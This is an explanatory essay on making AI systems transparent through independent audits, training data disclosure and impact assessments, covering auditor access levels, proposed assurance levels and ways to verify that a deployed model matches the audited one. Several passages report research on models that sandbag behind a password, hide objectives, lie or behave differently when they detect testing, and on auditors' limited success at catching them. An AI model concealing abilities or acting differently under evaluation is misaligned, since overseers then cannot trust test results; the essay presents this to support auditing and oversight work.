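# Independent audits, training data disclosure and societal impact assessments as ways of making AI transparent

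## What does each of the three measures tell people outside a company?

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means that people outside a company can learn enough about its systems to judge them. Three measures serve this purpose. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer and its customers checks claims or practices against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. With training data disclosure, a developer publishes information about the text, images and other material its model learned from. In an impact assessment, an organisation studies whom a system will affect, how, how badly, and what to do about it, usually before the system goes into use. Some developers describe their work openly, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies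 develop, test and safeguard most advanced models.

An employer that wants software to rank thousands of job applications will probably buy it. Most organisations buy AI rather than build it, as the trade association techUK points out in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, an article about the British science ministry's plans. The vendor may not have trained a model either, and may instead send each CV to a general-purpose model, the sort that can do many tasks and also runs chatbots, developed by a much larger company. The employer is then two companies away from the facts it needs.

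An audit can show whether a hiring tool finds good candidates and treats men and women alike, as its vendor promises, or at least reduce the employer's doubt. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) note in *Datasheets for Datasets* that Amazon cancelled an automated hiring system because it amplified the technology industry's gender biases. Information about the training data can help the employer judge whether the data behind this tool could have the same effect. An impact assessment should address, before the tool is used, what will happen to the applicants, including those whose CVs no human recruiter opens. A bank that wants to screen loan applicants faces the same questions.

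A good answer to one of these questions can hide a bad answer to another. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Clearview AI, a face recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, measured by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The company faced numerous legal actions over how it had obtained its pictures of faces, which the accuracy claim did not address.

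### How developers make a general-purpose model

Developers first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, which is a network of simple processing units. When the model makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. This process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. No programmer writes rules for judging a CV, so an inspector cannot look them up in the code.

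After pretraining, developers train the base model further on smaller, selected sets of examples and on feedback. They reward it for outputs that people prefer, or for correct answers where a program can check them, as in mathematics. Some of the data at this stage is synthetic, meaning that an algorithm or simulation generated it. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. A list of websites would therefore be an incomplete account of a model's training data, since the model may also have learned from another model that had its own training data.

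The model is one component of the system people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models it has run on. The developer adds an interface, filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and tools such as web access. The CV vendor adds its own instructions and may train the model further. Both companies can keep changing their parts after release.

Training data disclosure covers the early stages of development, from the pretraining corpus to the examples and feedback used later. An impact assessment covers the finished system's effects on particular people in a particular setting. Audits vary more in scope, since an auditor may examine the model, the product around it or the company's procedures. A clean result for one of these is little evidence about the others. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it an "abstraction error"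 to judge the whole from one part in isolation. They also argue that an audit of a downstream company, such as the CV vendor, would be fully credible only if an auditor had also examined the underlying model.

### Who examines, and what they can see

Standards bodies classify assessments by who carries them out. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes the first party as generally the supplier, the second party as generally the purchaser or user, and the third party as an independent entity with no interest in transactions between those two. If the CV vendor tests its own tool, that is a first-party assessment. If the employer tests the tool or hires a consultant to do so, the assessment is second-party. The international definition, which Electropedia's *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) reproduces with small changes, also requires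 a third party to be independent of both the provider and user interests. Independence from users matters because a buyer who has already promised the new software to the board, for example, is not neutral about the result.

Writers on AI do not all keep to this scheme. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of audits under EU law, classes audits by contractors the developer hires as second-party audits, and counts an organisation as a third party only if it has no contract with the developer. Other writers would call the same contractor a third party. Because of this confusion, Raji and colleagues look at the arrangement rather than the label: who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, and what happens to the findings. One of their examples is HireVue, a maker of hiring software, which engaged the consultancy ORCAA for an audit. They cite the conflicted reporting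 of the results as evidence that a company can distort even outside work when it controls publication.

An independent tester can still fail to measure the right thing. NIST had no stake in any vendor's sales and regularly tested commercial face recognition, but for years it did not measure differences between demographic groups. As Raji and colleagues recount, it therefore missed that the software could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. An outside study, Gender Shades, prompted NIST to look at these differences. It tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found that they were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates of up to 33% on darker-skinned women. Such work by academics, journalists and campaigners does not conventionally count as an audit, because nobody engages them to do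 it against a predetermined standard, but it has produced some of the most important findings in the field.

A company's evaluation of its own systems is still useful. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recommends a mix of internal and independent evaluation, partly because internal tests give outside evaluators something to verify.

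How much an outside evaluator can verify depends on access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view, such as the model's reasoning traces, the probabilities of its possible outputs, or a version without safeguards. White-box access extends to the model's weights and internal activity. Documentary access covers the company: its records, data, code, logs and staff. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use the term "outside-the-box" for much the same thing. They insist that auditors must state which access they had, because nobody can interpret the result without knowing it. Our employer, who tries the product before signing, has black-box access at best.

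### Disclosure and assurance

A company makes a disclosure when it publishes information about its system. Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit justifies in its conclusion, and it requires someone independent to investigate and vouch for what they find. The British government uses "assurance" more broadly. Its roadmap, quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), refers to ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems", which would include much of the testing that developers do themselves. Finance separates disclosure from assurance, in that a company prepares its own financial statements and an auditor then gives an opinion on them. Brundage and colleagues see the system card, the document in which a developer reports tests and safeguards when it releases a model, as the AI counterpart of the financial statement. They have also proposed a scale of four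 AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence a given audit deserves.

Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet, their standard form for describing a dataset, does not verify what the dataset contains. Readers can still easily mistake a long, detailed document for proof. If a developer leaves out a source, by oversight or on purpose, someone who has only the datasheet will not notice.

With an audit, outsiders have to trust the auditor instead of the company. Auditors can read material that is too sensitive to publish. Under the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, the company's board would receive the full report, while the public might see a summary or a redacted version. Outsiders learn little when an auditor confirms a vague claim, such as that the company thought about safety before release. Disclosure rules help because they can require companies to make definite statements,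 which an auditor can then test.

Even accurate, well-checked information has no effect until somebody acts on it. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) treats disclosure as an input to accountability, whose effect depends on liability law, regulation and whether customers can use what they learn. An employer can decline to buy a hiring tool, and a rejected applicant might bring a discrimination claim if the law allows it and she can get the evidence.

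Impact assessments fit this division awkwardly. The organisation that builds or uses the system normally writes the assessment, so a published one is a disclosure that readers have to take on trust. Its questions are also more open than an auditor's. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes audits from assessments by their outcome, since an effective external audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. In practice the categories overlap. Raji and colleagues' example of a third-party audit is a human rights impact assessment. Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility in 2018 to study the company's entry into Myanmar.

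### Where the three measures come from

Modern financial auditing emerged in the 19th century, when investors began to send large sums across borders, notably to finance American railroads. The energy company Enron is the standard example of the risk in relying on paid auditors. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was checking work that it had helped to design. After Enron's collapse, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The profession had largely overseen itself until then. Much of the public still believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors undertake to give only reasonable assurance.

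Dataset documentation is far newer. Gebru and colleagues circulated the first draft of their proposal on 23 March 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a datasheet on its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In their version, a dataset's creators explain who made it and why, what it contains, how they collected it, whether the people in it consented, what it should not be used for, and who maintains it. The researchers revised the questions after trials with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. After comments from lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with questions about the relevant facts.

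Google researchers followed in 2019 with model cards, which document models in a similar way. Datasheets are still recommended, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to add a training dataset to their registers only if it has a datasheet. But datasheets suit datasets that someone assembled deliberately and knows well. Gebru and colleagues conceded that creators who scrape a dataset from websites or social media may have no way to find out who the people in it are or ask for their consent. General-purpose models learn largely from this kind of material.

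Impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires an environmental impact statement for federal actions that significantly affect the environment. The statement describes the good and bad effects of a proposed action, such as building a highway, and usually sets out alternatives. It is meant to inform a decision and doesn't set a standard that the action must meet. Designers of AI impact assessments have kept the idea of studying effects in advance, and most also have an organisation assess its own plans.

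### Who uses the information

A regulator wants evidence that will hold up in a dispute over whether a company obeyed the law, and it can sometimes demand documents that the public never sees. The employer needs a shorter result that lets it compare two vendors on its own kind of job and applicant. Rightsholders (authors, photographers, publishers and other owners of works a developer may have copied) often want to know about a single work, so a summary by broad category may not help a novelist much if she wants to know about her novel. Researchers need enough detail about the method, and enough access, to repeat a test. NTIA therefore calls for disclosures whose detail suits the audience. In practice this means several documents, since the technical appendix that satisfies a researcher is useless to most job applicants.

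Applicants have the least leverage of anyone here. They did not choose the tool, they have no contract with the vendor or the model's developer, and they may not know that software ranked them. Raji and colleagues argue that internal audits mostly address the concerns of regulators and customers, because companies conduct them mainly to reduce legal risk. Companies that develop policing software, for instance, put the needs of the police first, although the people who live where the police use it may expect something quite different from it.

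## What can an auditor conclude from each kind of access?

Suppose a developer makes three claims about a general-purpose model: it refuses requests for help with cyberattacks, its weights are secure against theft, and staff followed the company's safety policy before releasing it. An auditor who can only send questions to the model will learn something about the refusals but almost nothing about the security of the weights or whether staff followed the policy. One harmful answer would disprove the claim about refusals, but even a thousand refusals wouldn't prove it, because the model might still comply with the next request. The table shows what an auditor can conclude from each kind of access alone.

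| Access | "The model refuses requests for help with cyberattacks" | "The weights are secure against theft" | "Staff followed the safety policy before release" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | One harmful answer refutes it; clean trials only limit how often it can be false | Out of reach | Out of reach, unless the released model does something that the policy rules out |
| Grey-box | As above, and the auditor can see whether the model or a separate filter refuses | Out of reach | As above |
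| White-box | The strongest search for failures, but still no proof that none exist | Out of reach | As above |
| Documentary | Shows what the developer tested and found | A gap in the controls refutes it; good controls support it without proving it | Records and interviews can confirm the steps that left a trace |

### Black-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can confirm that a model can do something from a single example, such as a working piece of attack code it produced. The auditor can also estimate averages, such as whether a hiring tool recommends men and women at the same rate, by running enough CVs through it. Showing that a model never does something is much harder. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. With such assumptions, an auditor can put an upper bound on how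 often the system fails.

If a model fails on any one trial with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than a few dozen trials, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%. The true rate may be zero, but a model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 3,000 trials one time in twenty, and it would fail about 100,000 times over 100 million uses. The auditor would need about 3 million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million.

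This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Testers often write one harmful request and reword it many times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a request, 3,000 prompts built from 30 requests amount to 30 trials, and the bound rises to 9.5%.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor's trials resemble real use, and deliberate misuse breaks this assumption. Attackers try variations until one works, then use it again and perhaps post it online, so a wording that would almost never come up in ordinary conversation can account for most of the harm. Casper and colleagues note that some attack algorithms produce prompts that look like gibberish to people, so human testers would be very unlikely to think of them. The assumption also fails if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

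Black-box results have other weaknesses. The auditor cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

A system affects people through its outputs, which an auditor with black-box access can test. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat this access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. Auditors can use the same method whatever is inside the system, and black-box access carries fewer risks for the developer than deeper access. It may well be enough for an employer who wants to know whether a hiring tool treats two groups alike.

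### Grey-box and white-box access

Grey-box access helps an auditor find out where a refusal comes from. An auditor who can switch off the filters can see what the model would do if they failed. Testing a version of the model without safeguards can confirm a dangerous ability that doesn't show in the public version, and output probabilities can reveal that a model which refused came close to complying. But a poor result on a dangerous task doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because the auditor may have prompted it badly.

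In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued for giving auditors more than black-box access. As far as the public knew, the outside audits that leading developers had accepted until then relied mainly on such access. Google had told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and had named input/output auditing as one of them. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

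They argue first that there are so many possible inputs that a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. An auditor with white-box access can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input would change the output. An algorithm can follow these gradients towards an input that makes the model fail. The auditor can also train the model further on a few examples, which sometimes brings back harmful abilities that the developer had tried to remove.

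White-box access can even provide some evidence that a problem is absent. An auditor with black-box access who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether any classifier can tell from the model's internal activity if a user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If none can, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that such methods were imperfect and that nobody had yet analysed a large model thoroughly.

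Researchers have since tested deeper access in staged audits, where the organisers know the right answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed.

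In a harder exercise, auditors judged only one of five models correctly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true abilities. One team prepared two models that did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three harmless models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They found one sandbagger, but missed the other and accused all three harmless models.

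The auditors then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, and this time they judged two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove concealment. The study covered only ten models, including those in an easier trial round, and one team of auditors, which is too few to estimate how often such audits fail. The sandbaggers' makers had also trained them to evade detection, so these models may be harder to catch than one that learned to sandbag by accident. Many safety decisions, though, depend more on what a model can do than on whether it was hiding that ability, and training access helped reveal what the models could do.

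Goyal and colleagues measured how much each extra layer of access helps an auditor. For a fairness audit, they trained 1,650 small classifiers and had an automated auditor estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power to use them, whereas access to internal activity cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap can be estimated from outputs alone. In another task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Its results improved as it saw more of the model's internal activity.

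Their third task was to detect lies by four language models. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. A detector with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90. A detector with only 100 transcripts and one layer of the model's internal activity scored 0.92, and further layers added little. A developer could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit of full access by sharing a single layer's activity. However, detectors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds. If such a detector finds no lies, an auditor can report that it found none of the kind it was trained on, but can't conclude that the model is honest.

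Even by inspecting the weights closely, auditors will not learn who else can copy them or whether anyone at the company skipped a safety review.

### Documentary access

To check whether staff followed the safety policy, an auditor reads the policy, lists the steps it requires before release, and looks for evidence of each one in checklists, test logs, approval emails and records of decisions. A missing approval or a test dated after the release refutes the claim that staff followed the policy. A complete set of records supports the claim to the extent that the records are genuine. Interviews help show whether staff make decisions as the policy describes. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, as saying that an auditor with a million documents is as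 stuck as one with none. He thinks auditors primarily need access to people.

Auditors can assess the security of the weights by examining who has permission to copy them and how the company would notice a theft. They can also hire penetration testers, who try to break in with the company's consent. A successful break-in refutes the claim that the weights are secure, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence for it because, as Brundage and colleagues explain, a hostile state could bring more skill and effort than the testers did.

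Records cannot show how a model behaves. Staff may follow a weak policy exactly and still release a dangerous model. But records can help an auditor decide what to test. For example, if an unrepresentative group rated the model's answers during training, the auditor has a reason to test for biases that group might have passed on.

A company can also withhold documents from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power a company's chips have used with the amount needed for its declared training runs, so that a large undeclared run would show up as a discrepancy. This is technically difficult, and in less demanding audits they expect auditors to take claims about computing largely on trust.

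### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who had a year may deserve more confidence than one who had the same access for three weeks. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 therefore combine access with time, methods and scope. Following a distinction used in finance, they also separate error (unintentional mistakes) from fraud (deliberate deception).

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Error or fraud? | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
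|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with reasoning traces, output probabilities and filters that the auditor can switch off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, some attacks, interviews with key staff | Some errors | Achievable; early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, samples of logs, decision records; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive attacks, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Errors, including negligence and selective reporting; seldom fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
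| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process and all relevant staff | Continuous monitoring, research on model internals, review of major decisions as they happen | Errors and most concealment | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several teams, tamper-evident logs, physical facilities at short notice | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Errors and fraud, including fairly small hidden training runs | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

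Brundage and colleagues place AAL-1 at the peak of current practice, and count the evaluator METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. Their sample conclusion for a three-week audit is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and another team with more time might find what this one missed. Some other professions would not call such a limited engagement an audit.

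At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. For instance, they could report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for one model. They still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

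The upper two levels were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared, and its projected dates for reaching them depended on significant investment starting soon. An auditor at AAL-3 could still miss a conspiracy whose members tampered with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is based partly on the verification of arms control treaties and is designed for an opponent with money and a strong motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top levels.

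### Four abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a correct conclusion about one part of a company can mislead readers about the whole.

Portfolio blindness comes from auditing only the most visible system. A company might pass an audit of its public chatbot while its engineers use a more capable internal model with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. Deeper access to the chatbot would not help, because the risk lies in a model the auditor never asked about.

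Configuration drift makes an audit result out of date. Even if the model's weights stay the same, the developer may connect the model to a new tool or relax a filter, and either change can make it easier to misuse. In the hiring example, if the vendor rewrites the CV-ranking tool's instructions after a March audit, the employer may learn little from that audit about the tool in June.

A system can also be unsafe even if its parts are safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still contribute to the same harm as part of an agent, which splits a task into steps and sends each one to the model separately, because the individual steps might not look harmful. Conversely, strong controls around a worrying model may keep the risk low.

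The last kind of error is examining the wrong security boundary. A company may protect its public interface well, with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but leave the servers that store its weights comparatively exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those protections. At least two frontier developers have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

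### Lessons from financial auditing

Financial auditors regularly examine secret records and publish conclusions that investors rely on, so confidentiality does not rule out a useful audit. But Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, as examples of how auditors' judgment can suffer when they depend on a few large clients and are under pressure to keep them. They propose that payment should never depend on the result, that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and that audit firms should avoid relying heavily on one client. In other fields, the usual warning threshold is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client. Specialist firms may find it hard to stay below that because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

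Even under these rules, an auditor whose fee is guaranteed may hope that the company will hire it again next year. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the field to move away from having companies pay their own auditors.

Financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, but the public mistakenly trusts them to catch it and could easily trust AI audits in the same way. A reader who sees that a company "passed an independent audit" may assume that the auditor checked whether the company lied, when an auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 largely assumes that it didn't. Brundage and colleagues see two honest options. Auditors can state plainly that they did not look for certain kinds of deception, or they can get the much deeper access needed to look for them.

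### Leaks, box-ticking and missing standards

Developers worry that deep access will lead to leaks. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Casper and colleagues had already suggested safeguards. An interface can let auditors run white-box analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors can also write their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. If they need unrestricted access, they can work on site, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality contracts and legal penalties can also restrain auditors, as they already do in finance. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, because competitors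 regularly try to recruit them.

These safeguards protect weights better than ideas, because an auditor can remember an idea without copying a file. Some also interfere with the audit. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion was to have the company's employees watch the evaluators work. But Brundage and colleagues recommend running tests where the company can neither watch nor influence them, because a company that sees the questions can prepare its model for them. The information a company most wants to protect may also be what an auditor needs to judge a risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

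Another objection is that audits turn into box-ticking, because companies that know which measurements count can improve them without making anything safer. Brundage and colleagues reply that standards should fix the goals of an audit and let auditors choose and change their methods. They also want an oversight body that inspects auditors' work and can withdraw their credentials. The American financial system has had such a body since the Enron reforms, and its inspectors still repeatedly find auditors following procedure too mechanically. Oversight can therefore expose box-ticking, but experience in finance gives little reason to think it will end the practice.

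The lack of settled standards is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues concede that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. They suggest that auditors can meanwhile use laws, industry practice and a company's own commitments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also leaves the level of access open, calling only for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels to fill this gap, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

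In late September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House plan for independent audits and internal controls. Duball (2026) describes the plan as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) objects that it doesn't define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. The gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

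In a nonbinding accord on 3 December, the companies and the government set a deadline at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies set dates in January for their control standards (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), so they are due to hire the auditors before they finish the standards for the controls being audited.

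## How can an auditor know that the tested system behaves like the one in use?

An auditor can test a model well and still publish a wrong conclusion about the product people use. The company may have supplied a different system from the one it deploys, or supplied the right system and changed it afterwards. Even if the systems are identical, the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

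Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it recognised a laboratory emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which came to light after researchers measured the exhaust of moving cars. An AI company could do something similar with less effort, because it runs its models on computers it controls and can send an auditor's requests to one model and the public's to another.

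### Comparing the two systems' outputs

An auditor can check whether a public service runs the model that was audited by saving the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts during the audit, then later sending the same prompts to the service from an ordinary account. The two sets of answers won't match word for word even when the model is the same, because a model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The auditor therefore starts with the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same probability distribution and looks for evidence against it.

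*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an inexpensive way to check whether the audited model and the public service behave alike. Two answers to the same prompt count as similar if they have the same tokens in the same positions. If A is the average similarity among the audited model's answers, B the average among the public service's answers, and C the average between the two groups, the test statistic is A + B − 2C. It should be close to zero if both groups come from the same model. To see how large it could be by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates it. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

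With 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt from each system, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. The differences included watermarks and quantisation, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save money. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always distinguished two different models, except within the Llama family, where its power was around 75% for some pairs. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights.

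Such a difference can appear even when a provider has not cheated. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large differences between instances of the same model, even from a reputable provider, because companies run models with different software. Providers also choose their own settings for randomness and add their own default instructions. An auditor who allows for this variation will accuse fewer honest companies but miss more substitutions.

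A provider may also use a substitute model for only some of the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) assumes that a dishonest provider would do this. If 10% of answers are replaced, an auditor who sends 200 requests gets only about 20 from the substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this case. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the claimed model and scores each answer by how unlikely that model would be to write it. Honest configurations tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor corrects for any shift across the whole batch and then counts the answers that still look very unlikely. The provider fails if the count is higher than honest configurations would normally produce.

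On 26 honest services, this test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of catching a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests, held to the same standard on false alarms, caught no substitutions in the settings where *API-TAIL* compared them. But in one of the 16 combinations, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the new test never caught a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. This is worrying because a safety auditor may well need to distinguish two close versions of one model.

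Auditors can compare agents by their actions instead of their text. *AgentProv* (2026) examines which tools a model chooses in a given situation, since small changes to its instructions rarely alter that choice. The method detected when one model was substituted for another in all 630 pairs tested.

Auditors can also use output comparison to detect later changes, by sending the same prompts on a schedule and comparing the new answers with the ones they saved. A significant difference shows that something has changed, but not whether the system has become more dangerous. The comparison covers only the prompts they sent, so it could miss a change that affects only one rare subject.

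Because configurations drift, audits also need rules for how long their results remain valid. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review, while things that change more slowly, such as a company's safety culture, could be reviewed periodically.

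### Signed records from hardware

Hardware attestation uses a secure chip to produce a signed record of what a server is running. The auditor and the developer first record a fingerprint of the model, a short number calculated from its weights that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. When a server loads a model into a protected area of memory, the chip calculates the fingerprint of what was loaded and signs it with a key that only the chip holds. The auditor checks the signature, compares the fingerprints and runs the tests in the same protected area, so the signed record links the results to that model. If a server in the public service later supplies a signed record with the same fingerprint, that server is running the same weights.

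This arrangement can also protect both sides' confidential material. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes a proposal from Koen van der Veen of OpenMined for attestable audits in which the developer does not hand over its model and the auditor does not reveal its private test questions.

The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the way it manages the keys. According to the workshop report, current systems give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which matters because the company under audit may keep the chips in its own building. These systems are also typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the guarantee for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, explicitly excludes sophisticated physical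 attacks.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a related use of the technology, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can decrypt data. The aims include protecting users' data and the model's weights. An auditor would also need to link a test result to a specific model.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a number that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, the developer calculates a proof that the committed weights produce this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, so cryptographers call it a zero-knowledge proof. If the developer used other weights, it could not in practice produce a valid proof.

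However, the proofs take a long time to make. A system called zkLLM took about 15 minutes in 2024 to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, according to dcolley (2026), in *Verifiable AI Inference*, an individual's survey of the field. Stored at 16-bit precision, such a model takes up 26 gigabytes, roughly a hundredth of the size of the largest models. For a small, simple network, noze calculates from timings published in 2026 that proving took 75 times as long as running the model. A newer system, NanoZK, can check the proof for one layer of a model in 24 milliseconds, but its published end-to-end measurements stop at a width of 128, and ordinary language models have widths in the thousands. The workshop report, however, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

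A simpler alternative is recomputation, in which the company logs its inputs and outputs and a checker reruns a sample to see whether the outputs match. Chips can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order, so a rerun may not match exactly even if the logs are accurate. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with this problem.

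By May 2026, Anthropic had publicly committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could attribute them to a specific set of weights. This would also reveal tampering by an insider, so companies have their own reasons to want it.

Attestation and cryptographic proofs can establish which model is running, but not whether it is safe. A model that gives detailed help with a cyberattack can still have a valid proof of its identity. A proof about the weights also doesn't cover the filters and instructions around them, unless the developer commits to those as well. Such a proof lets an auditor apply findings about the tested model to the model in use, but the findings apply only if the model behaves in use as it did in the test.

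### When a model recognises the test

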